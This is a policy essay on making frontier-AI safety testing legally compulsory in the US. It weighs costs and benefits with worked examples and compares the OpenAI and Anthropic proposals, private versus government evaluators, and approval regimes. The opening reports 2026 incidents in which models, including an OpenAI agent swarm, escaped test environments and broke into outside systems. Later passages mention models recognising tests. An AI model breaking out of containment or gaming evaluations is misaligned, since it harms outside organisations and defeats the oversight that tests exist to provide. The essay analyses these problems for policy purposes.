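During 2026, models from several developers reached real outside systems during testing or training, and some models broke into those systems. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the incidents prompted calls for stricter rules. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* describes the best-known case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and into another company's infrastructure.

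Both sides can use these incidents. They show that the dangerous capabilities are real and that voluntary precautions failed. But the developers involved included some of those that test most thoroughly, and in some cases the test itself put outsiders at risk. Similarly, the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test of whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down.

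In the model of a company's choice, h should therefore be a test's benefit to outsiders minus the harm it may do them. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 and a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of 500. Then h is 10 − 1, or 9. If careless testers raise the chance of causing the loss to 2%, h falls to zero. With b at 3 and c at 4, the law would then force companies to run a test that does more harm than good.

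A testing law therefore needs safety rules for the tests. Some developers have begun to write their own. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company has strengthened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring of models in training. He also wants companies to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would require outside evaluators to protect any model they receive with weakened safeguards. Each additional evaluator is another place from which such a model could escape or be stolen, which is a reason to prefer a few secure evaluators to many.

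A duty to test only before release can also come too late, since a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in September asking for evaluations before both internal and public deployment. OpenAI introduced a compulsory check of this kind for its Astra model before wider use inside the company. Testing before internal use would still not prevent harm during training, so developers need to contain a model from the start as well as test it later.

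### What a mandate would add

A law that requires testing brings two kinds of benefit. It stops companies that already test from quitting, and it brings in companies that don't. Suppose k companies test now and a share q of them would stop without a law, while m companies don't test and the law can reach a share r of them. The number of companies that test only because of the law is then

kq + mr.

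In the opening example, k is 5 and m is 3. If one of the five would otherwise quit (q = 0.2) and the law reaches all three holdouts (r = 1), the law adds 1 + 3 = 4 tests. If two of the holdouts are abroad and beyond its reach, it adds only 2. Each test has a net benefit of 9, so the law is worth 36 in the first case and 18 in the second. If enforcement costs 20, the law is worth having only in the first case.

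For AI, a large part of the benefit could come from keeping developers who already follow the norm from abandoning it. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for a law, but Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is public. So far, the leading developers have retreated more from their promises to act on test results than from testing itself. A law that required only testing would therefore protect the part of the norm least likely to disappear.

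The benefit of requiring holdouts to test their models depends on why they don't already. The direct cost of testing is unlikely to be the main reason for companies that spend billions on developing models. That cost matters more to newcomers, but most proposals, including Anthropic's, exempt small developers.

A law can help when a company skips tests because it fears losing business to faster rivals, since the law binds the rivals too. If the company instead doubts that the tests are any good, a fine can make it run them but not take them seriously, so its testing will be shallow. These doubts are sometimes reasonable, given what is known about test recognition, and the remedy is better tests.

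As Khan notes, the developer of an open model can't observe incidents once other people are running copies on their own computers, so a duty to report them hardly applies. Lehane argues that safety law shouldn't become an indirect policy against open models, because most of them compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier, and exempting them would then leave out an increasing share of dangerous models. A law that covered every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, could exempt most open models and still cover the most dangerous ones.

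Congress could regulate foreign developers to some extent. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, and Congress could likewise cover a Chinese company's paid service for American customers. Stopping Americans from downloading a model from a foreign website would be much harder.

Some foreign developers will not test their models, and the US government cannot make them. This weakens the case for compulsory misuse tests more than the case for compulsory loss-of-control tests. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can switch to an untested foreign model, so testing American models prevents less misuse. But if an American model might break into outside systems on its own, testing it protects people even if Chinese developers do not test theirs.

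Opponents also worry that testing would let foreign rivals catch up. In May 2026 President Trump abruptly put off signing a draft of his order on AI testing because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Testing would set developers back, but the setback is easy to exaggerate. If every release waits 30 days while the developer continues to work on its next model, its products stay 30 days behind where they would have been, and the delay doesn't grow with each release. A one-month delay would matter much more if the foreign rival were six weeks behind than if it were a year behind.

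### Who could check the tests

Shallow testing is hard for officials to detect, and vague legal terms make it harder. Khan cites computer security as a warning. In 2022 Congress ordered companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents they must report.

The wording of the September accord is also vague. A former staff member of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, makes this criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement because nobody can prove a breach of them. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes a firmer passage, in which the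 companies say they are committed to the controls. But they promise "robust" controls without defining the word, so this passage is hardly easier to enforce.

Secret standards create another difficulty. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks under the June order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise that the government has long used for export controls. The government published the encryption key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions classified.

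The government would also need people who can run the tests. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that this work requires expertise, resources and access that no state can fully replicate, but the federal government doesn't have enough of them yet either. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks experts would be a bigger constraint than computing power, because AI companies can pay them far more. CAISI's staff would need security clearances to use what other agencies know about weapons, and the agencies don't yet have a workable way to share it. Many of the best candidates would come from the companies they would be checking, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest.

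A deadline makes staffing more important. Suppose developers release 30 covered models a year and ten people need 30 days to test each one. If the releases were evenly spaced, about 25 testers could handle them. But competitors often release models close together, and five models at once would need 50 testers. An agency with a budget for only 25 would miss its deadlines when competition was most intense.

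Private evaluators could share the work, but few organisations are qualified. Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the September accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment or how independent they must be, so two developers could meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her point is correct, although her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

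Khan questions whether private assessors are needed at all. Governments usually license them when there are too many products for officials to check, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. ARI also thinks government should do the testing at first and hand it over gradually if a good private market develops. Anthropic would start with private evaluators, within six months of the law's enactment, although it acknowledges the field is immature. It says government testing could eventually supplement or replace them. Starting with government testing seems safer for the most dangerous tests, since they depend on classified knowledge and involve models without safeguards, but only if Congress pays for enough staff.

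### Why leading developers ask for a law

OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the testing that a law would require, and both want Congress to make it compulsory. OpenAI's Chris Lehane says that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer enough and that government should be able to block dangerous models.

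Their support is a reason for suspicion, because a law could raise their rivals' costs more than their own. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to The Star, and a single national rule might reassure investors. The Tribune article argues that the proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could be an effort to head off government regulation, and it objects particularly to letting companies run the body that sets the standards. These criticisms apply more to Amodei's proposal for an industry body than to Anthropic's proposal for a law, under which a government agency could act against Anthropic itself.

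OpenAI and Anthropic both support a law, but their proposals differ on how to enforce it and what happens to state laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Once the federal system was in place, it would override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's proposal would let an agency fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models, and would keep state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. Anthropic also says that obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

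Both proposals are narrow enough to spare most newcomers at first. A growing company would still face the full cost when it crossed the threshold, which OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify. Anthropic's version gives up more of the advantages that a self-interested company would want, which makes its support more credible. Neither proposal removes the advantage of a company whose staff already know how to run the tests.

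Khan thinks the most lasting influence comes from designing the tests. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers and rely partly on data they supply. Whoever decides what to measure also largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if a neutral agency signs the final document.

The organisations that wrote to the Senate therefore want government, not AI companies, to set the standards, and want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so they are hard to dismiss as one faction. Their letter doesn't explain how officials would get the expertise they need. ARI accepts elsewhere that developers' knowledge should inform the rules, so the practical disagreement is over who has the final say. Khan would let companies contribute openly,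 have others validate the methods, and leave the final text to a public body.

### The case for self-policing

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. The June order disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But he and six companies agreed in the September accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, so the administration hasn't permanently ruled out a law.

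A respectable argument for leaving testing to developers is that they know their models better than officials do and can change a test as soon as they find a better one. If they discover that a model recognises the standard test, they can write a new one the same week. A company legally required to run the old test would have to pay for both.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes self-regulation with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published four days earlier, he accepts that a federal law could help consumers and industry, as long as it overrides state laws. He thinks a patchwork of state rules would be costly and confusing.

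*A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), by another Cato writer, discusses an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Frazier would limit new rules to clear market failures that hold back AI adoption and research, or to cases where uncertainty about regulation prevents important development. Taken literally, this leaves out the main reason for compulsory testing, which is that a company may skip a test because strangers bear most of the risk. That is also a market failure, but it may speed up adoption until something goes wrong.

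Defenders of self-policing also have to account for the government's intervention in model releases without a testing law. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in 2026, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 gradually over two weeks. ARI says the administration had asked OpenAI to hold the model back, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. De Mooy says the government had published neither criteria nor timelines. Developers therefore already faced something like an approval requirement, without the predictability of a written rule. A libertarian who would rather have neither could still prefer a narrow statute.

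### Acting early or waiting

If Congress acts too early, it may require a poor test that companies must keep running after engineers have found a better one. If it waits, a disaster may happen before it acts. The harm from an early mistake depends largely on how quickly Congress can correct it.

Suppose legislators think a proposed test has a 60% chance of being sound, and they will know in a year whether it is. A sound test brings a net benefit of 40 a year, and a poor one a net loss of 30. If they require the test now and replace it after a year if it proves poor, their expected gain over waiting is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30, or 12.

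The result changes if replacing the poor test takes three years. The law then wastes 90, and the public also goes two years without a better test it could have had, worth 40 a year. The total loss is 170, so acting now is 44 worse than waiting (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 170 = −44).

But this assumes that legislators who wait a year will act after a year. Congress took six years, and needed a huge blackout, to pass the law that the electricity industry proposed in 1999. With delays like that, we would lose much more than one year's benefit by waiting. Lehane similarly argues that the greater risk now is waiting too long to take a first step. Public opinion may not shorten the delay much. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but it also reports that members of Congress had not agreed on the core of a law.

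Legislators can reduce the risk of acting early by requiring state-of-the-art testing, as the EU does, and letting an agency update the details. In the United States, the agency would normally have to publish each change and invite comments before the change could bind companies. Khan regards this process as a protection against capture as well as a delay. Anthropic suggests that government start with lighter powers and revisit them as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced. This is close to the gradual tightening that Acemoglu and Jackson recommend.

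Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws immediately, while the federal tests and evaluators that should replace them take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might have fewer legal duties than before. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal system is working.

### Test, admit evaluators or obtain approval

A legislature could require developers to do three different things, each stricter than the last.

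| Duty | What it adds | Main weakness | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and disclose the results | Customers, researchers and rivals can compare developers | A developer can run a weak test, or release the model despite a bad result | A standard format and someone to check what companies leave out |
| Admit outside evaluators | Someone other than the developer can find a shallow test | Developers may choose lenient evaluators | Qualified evaluators with full access and secure facilities |
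| Obtain approval before release | Officials can stop a dangerous model | Officials may delay safe models or favour some companies | Reliable tests, enough staff and a right of appeal |

Disclosure is the easiest duty to introduce because companies already publish reports that a legislature could use as a template. It is less useful the more companies leave out, and Khan points out that a developer could use exceptions for security and trade secrets to withhold almost anything. She proposes that companies file a complete report with a regulator, which could then check whether the public version was misleading.

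Outside evaluators deal more directly with shallow testing. Anthropic proposes giving them access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, and letting them publish their disagreements with the developer. It also suggests that government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, to discourage companies from looking for the most lenient evaluator. Random assignment made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. But a developer that disagrees with an evaluator's warning can still release the model.

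A duty to obtain approval closes that gap, but it also makes errors in the tests more harmful. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag about 14 models, of which only 4 or 5 are dangerous. Under a disclosure rule, these results would lead to questions and further tests, and an approval rule would also delay the 9 or 10 safe models. That delay could still be worthwhile if the dangerous models might kill thousands of people. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only half of the dangerous ones, 2 or 3 dangerous models will reach the public with official approval, and customers may take fewer precautions with them.

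A government can also keep the power to block a model without requiring approval for every release. Anthropic's draft bill would do this through a court. The company's framework suggests letting the agency act only on specific grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Officials then couldn't act on their own assessment of the risk, so they would depend on the evaluator to find the danger in time.

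How strong a compulsory evaluation is depends largely on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. OpenAI would let the developer release the model. Khan objects that the rule would then constrain developers least when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. That would give an understaffed agency more time without letting it delay a model indefinitely.
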